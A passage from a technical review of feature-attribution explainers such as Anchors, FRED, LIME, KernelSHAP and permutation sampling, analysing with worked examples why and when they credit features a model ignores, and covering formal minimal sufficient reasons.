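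### What the comparison leaves open

The exhaustive and released versions differ in both search and precision, which makes four combinations:

| | True precision | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate checked | Exhaustive Anchors: no ignored words, apart from the gap | Empirical Anchors: ignored words possible |
| Greedy search | Ignored words possible with some models | Default Anchors: "indie" listed |

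Lopardo and colleagues reason from the top left of the table to the bottom right, but to isolate the effect of the search, they would have to change only one thing at a time. They note that empirical Anchors does not satisfy Proposition 4 either. Empirical Anchors has no heuristic search, so something else must be responsible when it lists a word the model ignores.

"Optimization procedure" could be read more broadly to include KL-LUCB, the bandit algorithm that sets how many copies each candidate gets and when to stop in default Anchors. On this reading, the sampling errors of the released software are partly due to its search. This describes default Anchors fairly, but it does not explain the failures of empirical Anchors, which uses no bandit.

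### When greedy search fails with exact precision

A greedy search goes wrong on some models even with exact precisions. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if "not" and "bad" are both present or both absent. This is a crude version of negation, since "bad" alone is negative but "not bad" is fine. The text contains "not", "bad" and one word the model ignores, "film".

The empty anchor, which protects no words, has a precision of 1/2, because the two important words are both present with probability 1/4 and both absent with probability 1/4. Protecting only "not" leaves the precision at 1/2, because "bad" is still present only half the time. Protecting only "bad" gives the same result, because "not" is present only half the time. "Film" has no effect, so its precision is also 1/2, and all three words tie.

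A greedy search that breaks ties at random picks "film" first a third of the time. It then adds "not" and "bad" in either order, reaches a precision of 1 and returns all three words. If it starts with "not" or "bad", it adds the other in the next round and returns the correct pair. Exhaustive Anchors always returns this pair, since no single word or other pair meets the threshold.

More ignored words make this worse. With ten of them, the search picks at least one before it reaches "not" or "bad" in 10 cases out of 12, and the final anchor contains 3.3 ignored words on average. More samples would not help, because the precisions are already exact. Default Anchors uses noisy estimates, so it also chooses between the tied words more or less at random.

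A wider beam helps with short texts. With 12 words and the beam width of ten that Ribeiro and colleagues used, the search misses both important words only once in 66 runs. With 133 different words, it misses both 85% of the time, and every anchor it can then reach contains at least one ignored word.

Some explainers combine exact scores with a heuristic search. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) presents one that looks for the set of features with the highest expected prediction. The explainer describes the data with probabilistic circuits, a class of models that let it calculate this expectation without sampling. Its search adds one feature at a time and keeps a fixed number of the best sets at each size, called the beam. With 20 features, a maximum of five per explanation and a beam of ten, the search needs at most about 1,000 evaluations, whereas scoring every set of up to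 five features would take 21,699.

When two sets have the same expected prediction, this explainer selects the one whose values are more common. If an ignored feature leaves that prediction unchanged, the rule favours the smaller set without it, provided the search has reached that set. In the "not bad" example, the rule can instead bring an ignored word into the explanation. Suppose that "not" and "bad" each appear half the time, independently of the other words, and "film" appears more often. Then "film" is selected in the opening tie every time, and a search with a beam of one never reaches "not, bad" alone.

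The "indie" experiment, however, used a linear model. For such a model, a greedy search that knew the true precisions would never add an ignored word while the label could still change. Suppose an altered copy has lost its positive label. If we put the missing words back one at a time, the label must become positive again at some point, and only a word with a positive weight can cause that switch. Protecting that word never turns any other copy negative, so it raises the precision of the current anchor. Protecting "indie" leaves the precision unchanged, so the search would prefer the other word.

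So the conjecture fails for the example that motivated it. Default Anchors can list "indie" only because its estimates are noisy or because it stops before it has separated the candidates. The greedy search then cannot undo the mistake. Lopardo and colleagues could have checked this directly by also running empirical Anchors 100 times on the "indie" model.

### When sampling error is enough

Sampling error can put an ignored word into an anchor even when the search procedure is not at fault. Suppose a text has eight different words. The model ignores one of them and answers "yes" if at least two of the other seven are present.

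If the anchor is the ignored word, the answer changes when fewer than two of the seven relevant words survive. Of the 128 equally likely combinations, one has no survivors and seven have a single survivor, so the precision is $1 - 8/128$, or 0.9375. If the anchor is a relevant word, the answer changes only if all six others disappear, so the precision is $1 - 1/64$, or 0.984. Exhaustive Anchors would return one of the seven relevant words.

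If empirical Anchors makes ten copies for each candidate, an estimate can reach 0.95 only when all ten keep the label. This happens with probability $0.9375^{10}$, or 0.52, for the ignored word and 0.85 for each relevant word. When the ignored word passes, about six of the seven relevant words also pass on average, and every word that passes has an estimated precision of exactly 1. Empirical Anchors picks one of them at random, so it returns the ignored word about 8% of the time.

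Ten copies is a very small sample, and the error shrinks quickly with more. At 100 copies per candidate, the ignored word wins in roughly one run in 700. This supports the view that sampling error is the real problem and that more sampling can control it. But the two precisions in this example differ by almost 0.05, and a smaller gap would require many more copies.

### Confident predictions

Alibi's strict test for the empty anchor can also lead it to add a word the model ignores, even when nearly all copies keep the label. Suppose the empty anchor has a true precision of 0.97, and 97 of the first 100 copies keep the label. The estimate is exactly right, but the lower bound is only about 0.92, so the software adds an unnecessary word.

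About 470 copies with the same share of unchanged labels would raise the bound above 0.95. Seldon's code has a loop that makes more copies for the empty anchor, but it runs only while the bound is below 0.80. When at least 96 of the first 100 copies keep the label, the bound is already above 0.80, so the loop never starts with the default settings.

An exhaustive search that used the same test would not fix this. The estimate of 0.97 was correct, so estimation error is not the cause either. Alibi applies a stricter test to the empty anchor than to other anchors. With the looser test, it would accept the empty anchor on the first 100 copies about 82% of the time, instead of about 20%.

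Once the software has decided to add a word, several words may be equally acceptable. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) write in a short companion paper, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, that the official implementation is not designed to return the best anchor and picks one at random when several qualify. An experiment in *A Sea of Words* shows how much this matters. For a linear classifier, their theory predicts that Anchors will pick the words with the largest products of weight and TF-IDF factor. They trained a logistic model on each of three collections of reviews, ran default Anchors ten times on each review that the model had labelled positive, and compared the results with this prediction.

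| Reviews included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Model confidence below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Model confidence below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The figures are average Jaccard indices. On Yelp, the anchors match the predicted words well for reviews classified with low confidence, but share few words with them when high-confidence reviews are included. Three-layer neural networks gave a similar result on Yelp, with 0.50 for all reviews and 0.88 for those with a confidence below 0.85. The low scores show that for easy predictions, the words in an anchor have much less to do with what the model relies on most. They do not show that the model ignores those words, since a trained model gives most words at least some weight.

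### The cost of checking every candidate

Greedy mistakes would disappear if the software checked every anchor, but Ribeiro and colleagues ruled this out from the start as intractable. Proposition 3 shows what reliable estimates would also require.

A text of 20 words has 1,048,575 possible anchors. To satisfy Proposition 2 at the default threshold, the estimates must be accurate to about 0.0125. Setting the error probability to 5% gives

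$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2^{21}/0.05)}{2 \times 0.0125^2} \approx 56{,}000$$

copies for each anchor, or about 59 billion model runs for one explanation. At a thousand runs per second, this would take almost two years.

This is the worst case. The software could start with the shortest anchors and stop at the first length where one passes. If two words are enough, it checks only 210 candidates, and the same calculation gives about 29,000 copies for each. That makes 6 million model runs, or an hour and 40 minutes at the same speed. Exhaustive search is therefore feasible for a short text, a fast model and a short anchor, but it still takes far more model runs than default Anchors, which takes thousands.

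Lopardo and colleagues' comparison between empirical and default Anchors took about half an hour on restaurant reviews and more than 24 hours on Yelp reviews.

### FRED

The same researchers later designed FRED (Faithful and Robust Explainer for textual Documents), which avoids the heuristic search. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) present it in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*. FRED looks for words whose removal weakens the prediction, whereas Anchors looks for words that preserve the prediction when they are kept.

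For a set of words $c$, FRED measures the drop in the model's average confidence when all words in $c$ are missing:

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{every word in } c \text{ is replaced}].$$

Here $x$ is an altered copy in which each word has a 1/2 chance of being replaced. FRED gives each word a score equal to its own drop. It also lists the smallest set of words whose drop is at least 15% of the average confidence. To find this set, it checks all single words, then all pairs, and so on up to ten words, and stops at the first set that reaches the threshold. It also shows the user lightly altered copies that received a different label.

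FRED reduces computation by reusing samples. It makes one collection of about 3,000 copies and estimates the drop for every set from the copies in which all words of that set are missing.

With exact drops, FRED would satisfy the dummy axiom. Replacing an ignored word does not change the model's output, so the word's score is zero, and adding it to a set does not change the set's drop. FRED would also avoid the gap in Proposition 4, because a set of only ignored words has a drop of zero and can't reach a positive threshold. Lopardo and colleagues do not state this as a result, but they prove two others that assume exact drops. For a linear model, FRED lists only words with positive weights, starting with the most influential. For a model that requires several words to be present, FRED picks the required word that occurs least often.

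The guarantees for estimated drops are much weaker. One is that the estimates approach the true values as the number of copies grows without limit. Another, which is the reason for using about 3,000 copies, is that any particular set of ten words has a 95% chance of being entirely absent from at least one copy. One copy is enough to calculate an average, but not an accurate one. The number of usable copies halves with each additional word, from about 1,500 for a single word to 750 for a pair, 94 for five words and three for ten.

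This hardly matters for the scores. If the model answers "yes" in half the copies and "no" in the other half, an ignored word typically gets a score within about 0.01 of zero. That breaks the axiom but is unlikely to mislead anyone. Lists are more vulnerable, as the "great indie film" example shows. The average output of that model is 0.875, so a set must have a drop of at least 0.131. Removing "great" lowers the average output to 0.75, a drop of 0.125, just too small. Exact FRED would therefore move on to pairs and return two of the positive words, such as "great, superb", with a drop of 0.375.

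The pair "great, indie" has the same true drop as "great" alone and should also fail. But with about 750 usable copies, its estimated drop reaches the threshold in roughly 31% of runs. If FRED checks the pairs in text order, it reaches "great, indie" and "great, film" before "great, superb". In about a quarter of runs, no single word reaches the threshold and one of those two earlier pairs does, so the list contains an ignored word. The example is unfavourable because "great" falls so close to the threshold, but it shows that FRED can list an ignored word even though it checks every set in turn.

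Lopardo and colleagues tested FRED's robustness, which they define as the average Jaccard index between repeated explanations of the same text. On restaurant reviews with the language model RoBERTa, FRED scored 0.93 and Anchors 0.85. On tweets with a random forest, FRED scored 0.89 and Anchors 0.49. An explainer that listed the same ignored word every time would get a perfect score, so these results show that FRED is often more repeatable than Anchors, but not that it leaves out ignored words.

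FRED does worst when almost nothing in the text affects the classifier's output. If no set reaches the threshold, the published pseudocode returns the set with the largest estimated drop, and the estimates for long sets are the noisiest. For a classifier that always gives the same answer, every drop is zero, and the pseudocode returns the last set it checked, which can contain ten ignored words.

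In one of the tests, which came close to this situation, Lopardo and colleagues applied DistilBERT, a smaller language model, to restaurant reviews without training it further on them. It was right only half the time. The version of FRED that masks words listed 70% of the words in the average review, although removing them all lowered the model's confidence by only 0.02. Anchors listed 13% of the words.

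## The view that sampling error is the problem and can be controlled

If features the model ignores get credit only because an explainer's estimates are noisy, the problem can be controlled by measuring the noise and taking more samples until it is small enough. The best evidence for this view comes from LIME. Damien Garreau and two other researchers have worked out what LIME's scores converge to as the number of samples grows.

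### LIME on tables

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, studied the default version of LIME for tables of numbers. It splits each feature's range into four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data. To make an altered copy, it independently picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin. It makes 5,000 copies and runs the model on all of them.

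LIME then reduces each copy to a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means a feature stayed in the same bin as in the original input and 0 means it moved. It fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from these rows, giving more weight to copies that share more bins with the original. The fitted coefficients are the scores, and the user normally sees the largest ones.

Garreau and von Luxburg's Proposition 9 covers any model with bounded outputs. If the model does not use feature $j$, the coefficient of $j$ tends to exactly zero as the number of copies grows. The reason is easiest to see when all copies count equally. With $p$ bins per feature, the coefficient then tends to

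$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid x_j \text{ in the original bin}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

This compares the model's average output when feature $j$ stays in its bin with its average output overall. If the model ignores $j$, the two averages are equal, because LIME draws the other features independently of $j$. The unequal weights don't change this, since each copy's weight is a product with one factor per feature, and the factor for $j$ cancels.

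They also tested the result on wine quality data. They trained a kernel ridge regressor, a smooth nonlinear model, that did not use the last six features, and ran LIME on it repeatedly. Those features' coefficients were zero "up to noise from the sampling". A single run gives small positive or negative numbers scattered around zero.

The proof leaves out two parts of LIME. One is a small penalty on large coefficients, which makes almost no difference with 5,000 copies. The other is feature selection, an optional step that picks a few features before the final fit. Feature selection matters more because it turns scores into a list.

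Garreau and von Luxburg also give a formula for a number of copies sufficient to bring the coefficients within a chosen distance of their limits, but the number is far too large to use. For ten features and outputs between −1 and 1, the formula requires about $10^{20}$ copies to guarantee a total error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Their experiments agree well with the theory at 5,000 copies, so the formula greatly overstates how many are needed. Running LIME several times with different random seeds is the practical way to find out how noisy it is on a given input.

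### LIME on text

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, report that they tried to prove the same result for text but could not, although one would expect it to hold. Their other results are mostly reassuring. If the model always gives the same output, every word's coefficient tends to zero. If the output depends only on whether one word is present, that word's coefficient tends to 1 and all the others to zero.

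They also tested a small decision tree on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. The tree outputs 1 if the review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In 100 runs with the default 5,000 copies, these three words got clearly positive scores and the others stayed near zero. With 50 copies of a similar review, the scores varied widely from run to run.

"Near zero" cannot be improved to "zero", though, as one can see from a formula in the same paper. Take a model that outputs 1 if a text contains both "very" and "good", and 0 otherwise. Let the text have $d$ distinct words, and let all copies count equally. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula then simplifies to

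$$\beta_{\text{ignored}} = -\frac{1}{d(d-1)}, \qquad \beta_{\text{very}} = \beta_{\text{good}} = \frac12 - \frac{1}{d(d-1)}.$$

In a text of ten words, the attribution of each ignored word tends to −0.011 as the number of samples grows, and that of each of the two relevant words tends to 0.489. With LIME's default weights, the limits are about −0.008 and 0.65. Taking more samples will not remove the −0.008, so text LIME violates the dummy axiom.

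The cause is the way LIME removes words from text. It first draws how many words to remove, from one to all of them, and then chooses which. The removals are therefore not independent. If "film" is still there, LIME has probably removed few words, so "very" and "good" are more likely to be there too. The linear fit corrects for most of this. But LIME always removes at least one word, so a copy that keeps both "very" and "good" is slightly more likely to have lost "film" than the fit accounts for, and "film" ends up with a small negative score. With equal weights, the limit would be exactly zero if LIME were as likely to remove no words as any other number.

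This bias is small and shrinks quickly in longer texts, to about −0.001 with 30 distinct words and equal weights. In the ten-word text, it is roughly the same size as the sampling noise of a default run, which is about 0.009. The claim that ignored words get credit only through sampling error is therefore nearly right as a description of what users see, although mathematically it holds for LIME on tables but not on text.

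### Lists of the top features

LIME usually shows only a chosen number of the largest scores, such as six in an example from Mardaoui and Garreau. If only two words in a ten-word text matter to the model, a list of six must include four that the model ignores, even if every score is accurate. More sampling only affects which four appear.

Shortening the list only partly solves the problem, because nobody knows beforehand how many features the model uses. Words the model ignores can also push words with a weak but real influence off the list. Suppose a text contains 20 ignored words, and each score has a typical error of 0.009. The largest error among the 20 will usually be around 0.02, so a word with a true score of 0.01 will probably rank below at least one ignored word.

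This second problem is sampling error, and four times as many copies would halve the noise. The first comes from how the results are presented. An explainer can avoid it only by letting the length of the list vary and leaving out any feature whose score is indistinguishable from zero.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, also fits a linear model to altered copies. It differs from LIME in its weights and in one constraint, and with these changes the fit gives Shapley values. Each copy corresponds to a coalition $S$, the set of features that keep their original values. With $d$ features, KernelSHAP chooses scores $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ that minimise

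$$\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

where the sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. The scores must also add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the gap between the model's outputs with all features and with none.

If the sum includes every coalition, the result is exactly the Shapley value, and ignored features get zero. But 30 features have more than a billion coalitions, so KernelSHAP usually runs the model on a random sample of them. The constraint still holds in full, which is how an ignored feature can receive a large score.

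Take again the model whose output is 1 if features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise. It ignores feature 3, and the exact answer is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Suppose the sample contains only the coalitions {1} and {2}. The output is 0 for both, so the fit minimises $\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2$, which gives $\beta_1=\beta_2=0$. Feature 3 is absent from both coalitions, so its score doesn't affect the fit. Since the three scores must add up to 1, feature 3 gets all the credit.

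Now add the complement of each coalition, meaning the features it leaves out. The complement of {1} is {2, 3}, and the complement of {2} is {1, 3}. The output is 0 for these as well. Since the scores add up to 1, $\beta_2+\beta_3$ equals $1-\beta_1$, and $\beta_1+\beta_3$ equals $1-\beta_2$. The fit now minimises

$$\beta_1^2+(1-\beta_1)^2+\beta_2^2+(1-\beta_2)^2,$$

which gives 1/2 for each of the first two features and leaves nothing for the third.

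| Coalitions in the sample | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {1}, {2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All six | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Two random draws will produce the first row only once in 18 attempts, but they usually produce a smaller error. With $n$ independent draws, the score of feature 3 has a typical error of about $0.41/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.04 for 100 draws. Keeping the score within 0.01 of zero with 95% confidence takes about 6,400 draws. That many draws would be pointless with only six coalitions, but independent sampling improves just as slowly when there are many features.

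In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) used KernelSHAP 250 times to explain one prediction from a model trained on census income data, and compared the results with the true values. Nearly all of the error was random scatter rather than bias, so more samples do address the problem for KernelSHAP, unlike for text LIME. They also proposed drawing each coalition together with its complement, which in their experiments reduced the scatter for the same number of model runs.

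Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that, for a model with no interactions among more than two features, paired KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values once the sample is large enough for the fit to have a single solution. The example is such a model, since its only interaction is between features 1 and 2. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* reports that the widely used shap library already pairs samples by default, so the first row of the table, which describes the plain version of the method, does not show what users of that library get by default.

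Pairing does not restore the dummy axiom for other models. Suppose there are four features, and the output is 1 only if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present. The exact answer is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Suppose the sample consists of the coalitions {1}, {2} and {3} and their complements. The output is 0 for all six, because each complement lacks one of the three necessary features. By the same reasoning as before, the fit gives 1/2 to each of features 1, 2 and 3. These add up to 3/2, but the total must be 1, so the ignored feature 4 gets −1/2.

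According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), the shap library starts with all coalitions of one feature and all coalitions that lack one feature, then works towards the middle sizes. In this example, the first stage would give (3/8, 3/8, 3/8, −1/8). With four features, the remaining six coalitions are easy to run and give the exact answer. With 30 features, of which the model again requires three, the first stage takes 60 runs and gives each of the 27 ignored features −1/60. As in text LIME, the error comes from fitting a linear formula to a nonlinear model using an incomplete set of copies. If the model's output is a sum of separate effects, KernelSHAP is exact once it has enough different coalitions.

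*PolySHAP* (2026) extends the formula with terms for interactions, such as an effect that appears only when two particular features are both present. With enough samples, a version with interactions among up to three features was more accurate than one with only pairs, which was more accurate than KernelSHAP. Under paired sampling, the version with pairs lost its advantage because, as *PolySHAP* proves, paired KernelSHAP already gives the same estimates. Improving on paired KernelSHAP this way requires interactions among three or more features, and the number of terms grows quickly.

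### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values without fitting a formula. It averages each feature's credit over randomly drawn orders in which features are added. A feature the model ignores gets exactly zero credit in every order, so its score is zero even if only one order is sampled.

The scores of the other features can still be wrong. In the four-feature example, the order 1, 4, 2, 3 gives all the credit to feature 3, and the reverse order gives it all to feature 1. The average of the two is (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), which is wrong for features 1, 2 and 3 but right for feature 4. Sampling error here only moves credit between features that the model uses.

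KernelSHAP and permutation sampling converge to the same quantity but use their samples differently. KernelSHAP estimates all scores together, so an error in one has to be balanced elsewhere, possibly on an ignored feature. Permutation sampling measures each feature by comparing outputs when only that feature changes. This difference is the main reason to look at how an explainer uses its samples before blaming sampling itself.

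For a sampling-based explainer to reliably give an ignored feature zero attribution, the model must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. The explainer must also use the same replacement values before and after it adds a feature. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income and ignores the postcode. To measure the effect of the postcode when income is absent, the explainer has to fill in some income. If it fills in a high income for the first run and a low one for the second, the score drops, and the explainer attributes the drop to the postcode. If it uses the same income for both runs, the difference is zero.

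Permutation sampling can take many model runs. One order of 30 features takes 31, so 5,000 runs cover about 160 orders. Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP partly because it reached similar accuracy with fewer runs than earlier sampling methods, which estimated each feature separately. That advantage may have shrunk. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order and its reverse give exact values if no interaction involves more than two features. They recommend the permutation version over paired KernelSHAP because it also gives exact values for features with purely additive effects, even when other features interact in more complicated ways.

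A feature can also score zero without being a dummy. Feature 2 scored zero in the order 1, 4, 2, 3, although the model requires it, and the reverse order didn't correct this. An explainer that removes features with a score of zero will never list one the model ignores, but after only a few orders it may leave out some that the model uses.

### Measuring the error

When an explainer's scores do scatter, the next step is to estimate by how much. Mayer and Wüthrich derived a formula for the scatter of KernelSHAP scores and checked it on a small game with four players. They repeated the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, from 256 to 65,536. The scatter shrank with the square root of the sample size, and the formula predicted it accurately even at 256. On a real model, the formula's inputs must be estimated, which can be done from the same sample. Covert and Lee had earlier developed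 a way to estimate the uncertainty during a run and predict how many more samples KernelSHAP will need.

*Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) rewrites Shapley's axioms so that they apply to estimates. Under its version of the dummy axiom, if a player's true value is zero, the estimate must be within $\varepsilon_2$ of zero. For other players, the allowed error also includes a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the true value. The estimates count as fair if all the conditions hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. Exact Shapley values meet this standard with $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\delta$ all set to zero. In the three-feature example, an estimate from 6,400 independent draws meets the condition for the ignored feature with $\varepsilon_2=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$.

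Such a standard makes the sampling view precise, but someone has to choose the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 is strict if the important features score 0.5 and useless if they score 0.02. The relaxed axiom also concerns only scores, so an ignored feature can still appear on a list unless the list excludes every score below the tolerance.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each score a range of plausible values instead of a single number. A reader can then disregard a feature whose range includes zero. The researchers tested whether explanations with low uncertainty are better in a study with 31 people and 15 images of handwritten digits. They hid the parts of each image that the explainer had marked as most important and asked people to name the digit. People were wrong 25.7% of the time when LIME had chosen the parts and 30.7% when BayesLIME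 had, which suggests that BayesLIME had picked out parts that carry more information. The improvement is modest, and the study tested what people need to recognise a digit, not whether the ranges correctly include zero for pixels the model ignores.

Ranges and tests also need a correction when there are many features. Suppose a text has 30 words and the model ignores 28 of them. If each word has a 95% range, an average of 1.4 ignored words will have a range that excludes zero by chance. A standard correction for 30 comparisons makes every range about 60% wider. This reduces the chance of any such mistake to at most 5%, but the test will miss more of the words with a weak influence.

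A significance test can only protect against random error. In the ten-word "very good" text, LIME's scores for ignored words converge to about −0.008. With the default 5,000 copies, the noise hides this. With about 50,000 copies, any given ignored word would be significant about half the time, even in a corrected test, and with more copies almost always. A significant result would correctly show that the score is not zero, but not that the model uses the word. For text LIME, setting a minimum size for scores is safer than using a significance test alone.

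Tests for rankings address lists more directly. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) develops methods to check whether the top-ranked features belong at the top, and to keep sampling until they do with high probability. This suits LIME's fixed-length lists. But if a list is longer than the number of features the model uses, the last places go to features tied at zero. No amount of sampling can separate these, so a test that never succeeds suggests that the list is too long.

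Some recent explainers have errors that extra samples cannot reduce, because they don't sample when they explain. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses Seq2SHAP, a neural network trained to predict Shapley values directly, to explain a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Such a network is fast, but its design doesn't guarantee that an ignored input gets a score of zero, so the paper tested by experiment whether Seq2SHAP satisfies the dummy axiom.

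The test covered 32 examples with a total of 802 input parts. For each example, the researchers drew 32 coalitions and measured how much adding each part changed the output. They called a part a near-dummy if its largest change was below a chosen fraction of the total effect. Seq2SHAP's scores for these parts were about as close to zero as KernelSHAP's with 1,500 coalitions.

This is encouraging for trained explainers, though the method they are compared with has the same weakness. Each example has about 25 parts, so a given part could be added to more than 16 million coalitions, and the test covered at most 32 of them. A part could pass as a near-dummy and still matter in an untested coalition, which is why the paper describes its tests as approximate.

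### Models with random outputs

Permutation sampling gives ignored features a score of exactly zero only if the model is deterministic, and most chatbots are not. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and then usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The answers before and after adding a feature can therefore differ by chance, even if the feature has no effect.

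Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined which of Shapley's axioms survive. They turn each answer into a number, for example by measuring how similar it is to the answer to the full prompt, and treat parts of the prompt as players. They compare four methods:

| Method | How it works | Model calls for ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Shapley value | Asks the model again every time a coalition comes up | 10,240 |
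| Cached Shapley value | Asks once per coalition and stores the answer | 1,024 |
| Sliding window, width 3 | Varies three neighbouring features at a time and keeps the rest | about 64 |
| Leave one out | Removes one feature at a time from the full prompt | 11 |

Only the cached version satisfies efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the total. The plain version fails because each coalition appears in several comparisons, and fresh answers to the same prompt do not cancel. According to Naudot and colleagues, all four versions satisfy the dummy axiom, but they describe this for the plain version as an "if observed, then guaranteed" property, meaning that a feature scores zero if adding it never changes any measured value. With random answers, this condition will almost never hold, even for a feature with no influence, so the axiom does little to ensure that such features score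 zero.

Caching does not fix this, although it makes the model look deterministic. Suppose a program asks a language model to rate the urgency of a medical case from 0 to 1. The case has two fields, a symptom and a record number, and the program deletes the record number before it writes the prompt. The record number is then a true dummy. The explainer asks once for each combination of fields and stores these ratings:

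| Fields present | Stored rating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Record number | 0.26 |
| Symptom | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.82 |

The first two prompts are identical, and so are the last two, so the ratings within each pair differ only by chance. But the record number raises the rating by 0.06 when it is added first and by 0.02 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.04. The symptom gets 0.58, and the two add up to 0.62, as efficiency requires. The proof that caching satisfies the dummy axiom is still correct, because the record number, though a dummy in the program, does make a difference in the table of stored ratings.

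A simple repair in this case is to store each answer under the exact text of the prompt instead of the list of fields. The two identical prompts in each pair would then share one answer, and the record number would get an attribution of exactly zero. This works for any feature that the program drops before calling the model.

Caching doesn't work for words that reach the model without affecting its answers, because removing them changes the prompt. The explainer can only query the model several times and average the answers. If single ratings in the example vary by about 0.05, so does the score of an irrelevant field. Reducing this to 0.01 takes 25 answers for each of the four combinations, or 100 calls for two fields. Naudot and colleagues note that repeated sampling makes the scores more stable but does not restore efficiency. They also warn that caching may give users the impression that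 the model is less random than it is.

Randomness also makes it less clear what counts as a dummy. A dummy could be a feature that never changes the probabilities of the possible answers, or one that never changes the average of the numbers computed from those answers. An instruction that made ratings more erratic without changing their average would be a dummy only in the second sense. Averaging over many answers can test only for the second sense, so with enough samples such an instruction would get a score near zero even though it affects the model.

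In a small experiment, Naudot and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4.1 mini to name the most likely disease for lists of symptoms. They compared the plain Shapley value with the three methods that need less computation. The cached scores agreed with it most consistently as the number of symptoms changed, while the leave-one-out scores fluctuated most. The plain Shapley value is itself noisy here, so some of the disagreement may come from that noise rather than from the methods. The experiment also did not include a symptom known to be irrelevant, which would have shown directly how much credit an ignored feature gets from randomness alone.

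## The view that only exact explanations can be trusted

Sampling can make an error unlikely but cannot rule it out. Some researchers in logic and automated reasoning, including Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Adnan Darwiche, think this is not good enough for models that help decide who gets a loan or leaves prison early, and they want explanations that come with a proof. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) reject the defence that SHAP has proved itself in thousands of studies, because "rigor cannot be established by popularity". They want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on it.

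### Minimal sufficient reasons

Suppose a model $f$ gives the input $v$ the label $c$. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if every input that agrees with $v$ on $S$ gets the same label:

$$f(x) = c \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ with } x_S = v_S.$$

A minimal sufficient reason, which Marques-Silva and his co-authors call an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. In the "great indie film" text, "great" alone is a minimal sufficient reason, since the label stays positive whatever happens to the other six words. "Superb" and "lovely" are two more. An anchor must preserve the label in only 95% of altered copies, whereas a sufficient set must preserve it for every possible input.

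A minimal sufficient reason cannot contain a dummy feature. Suppose $S$ contains a dummy $j$, and take any input $x$ that agrees with $v$ on the rest of $S$. Changing $x_j$ to $v_j$ gives an input that agrees with $v$ on all of $S$, so its label is $c$. The change does not affect the output, so $x$ also has the label $c$. Therefore $S$ without $j$ is still sufficient, and $S$ is not minimal.

This proof makes no assumptions about sampling and has no gap like the one in exhaustive Anchors. If a classifier labels every text "positive", the empty set is sufficient, so it is the only minimal sufficient reason.

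### Dropping one feature at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, find minimal sufficient reasons with a five-line algorithm. It starts with the set of all features. For each feature in turn, a solver searches for an input that agrees with $v$ on the other features still in the set but gets a different label. The algorithm drops the feature if there is no such input and keeps it otherwise.

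Ignatiev and colleagues translate the model into logical and arithmetic constraints. The solver, Z3, then either finds a solution or proves that none exists, without trying inputs one by one.

Their running example is a model that sorts zoo animals into seven classes. It consists of boosted trees, which are small decision trees whose scores add up. In this simplified version, each class has one tree, and each tree asks one question:

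| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The model predicts the class with the highest score. It classifies a bear as a mammal because a bear gives milk. The algorithm can drop "no feathers" from the explanation, because 0.3615 is higher than every other score in the table. It must keep "milk", because the model would classify an animal with feathers and no milk as a bird. It can drop all the other features, so the explanation is "milk".

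For a pit viper, the minimal set of features the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it tests them. If it tests "venomous" before "tail", the set is no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. If it tests "tail" first, the set includes "venomous" instead of "tail".

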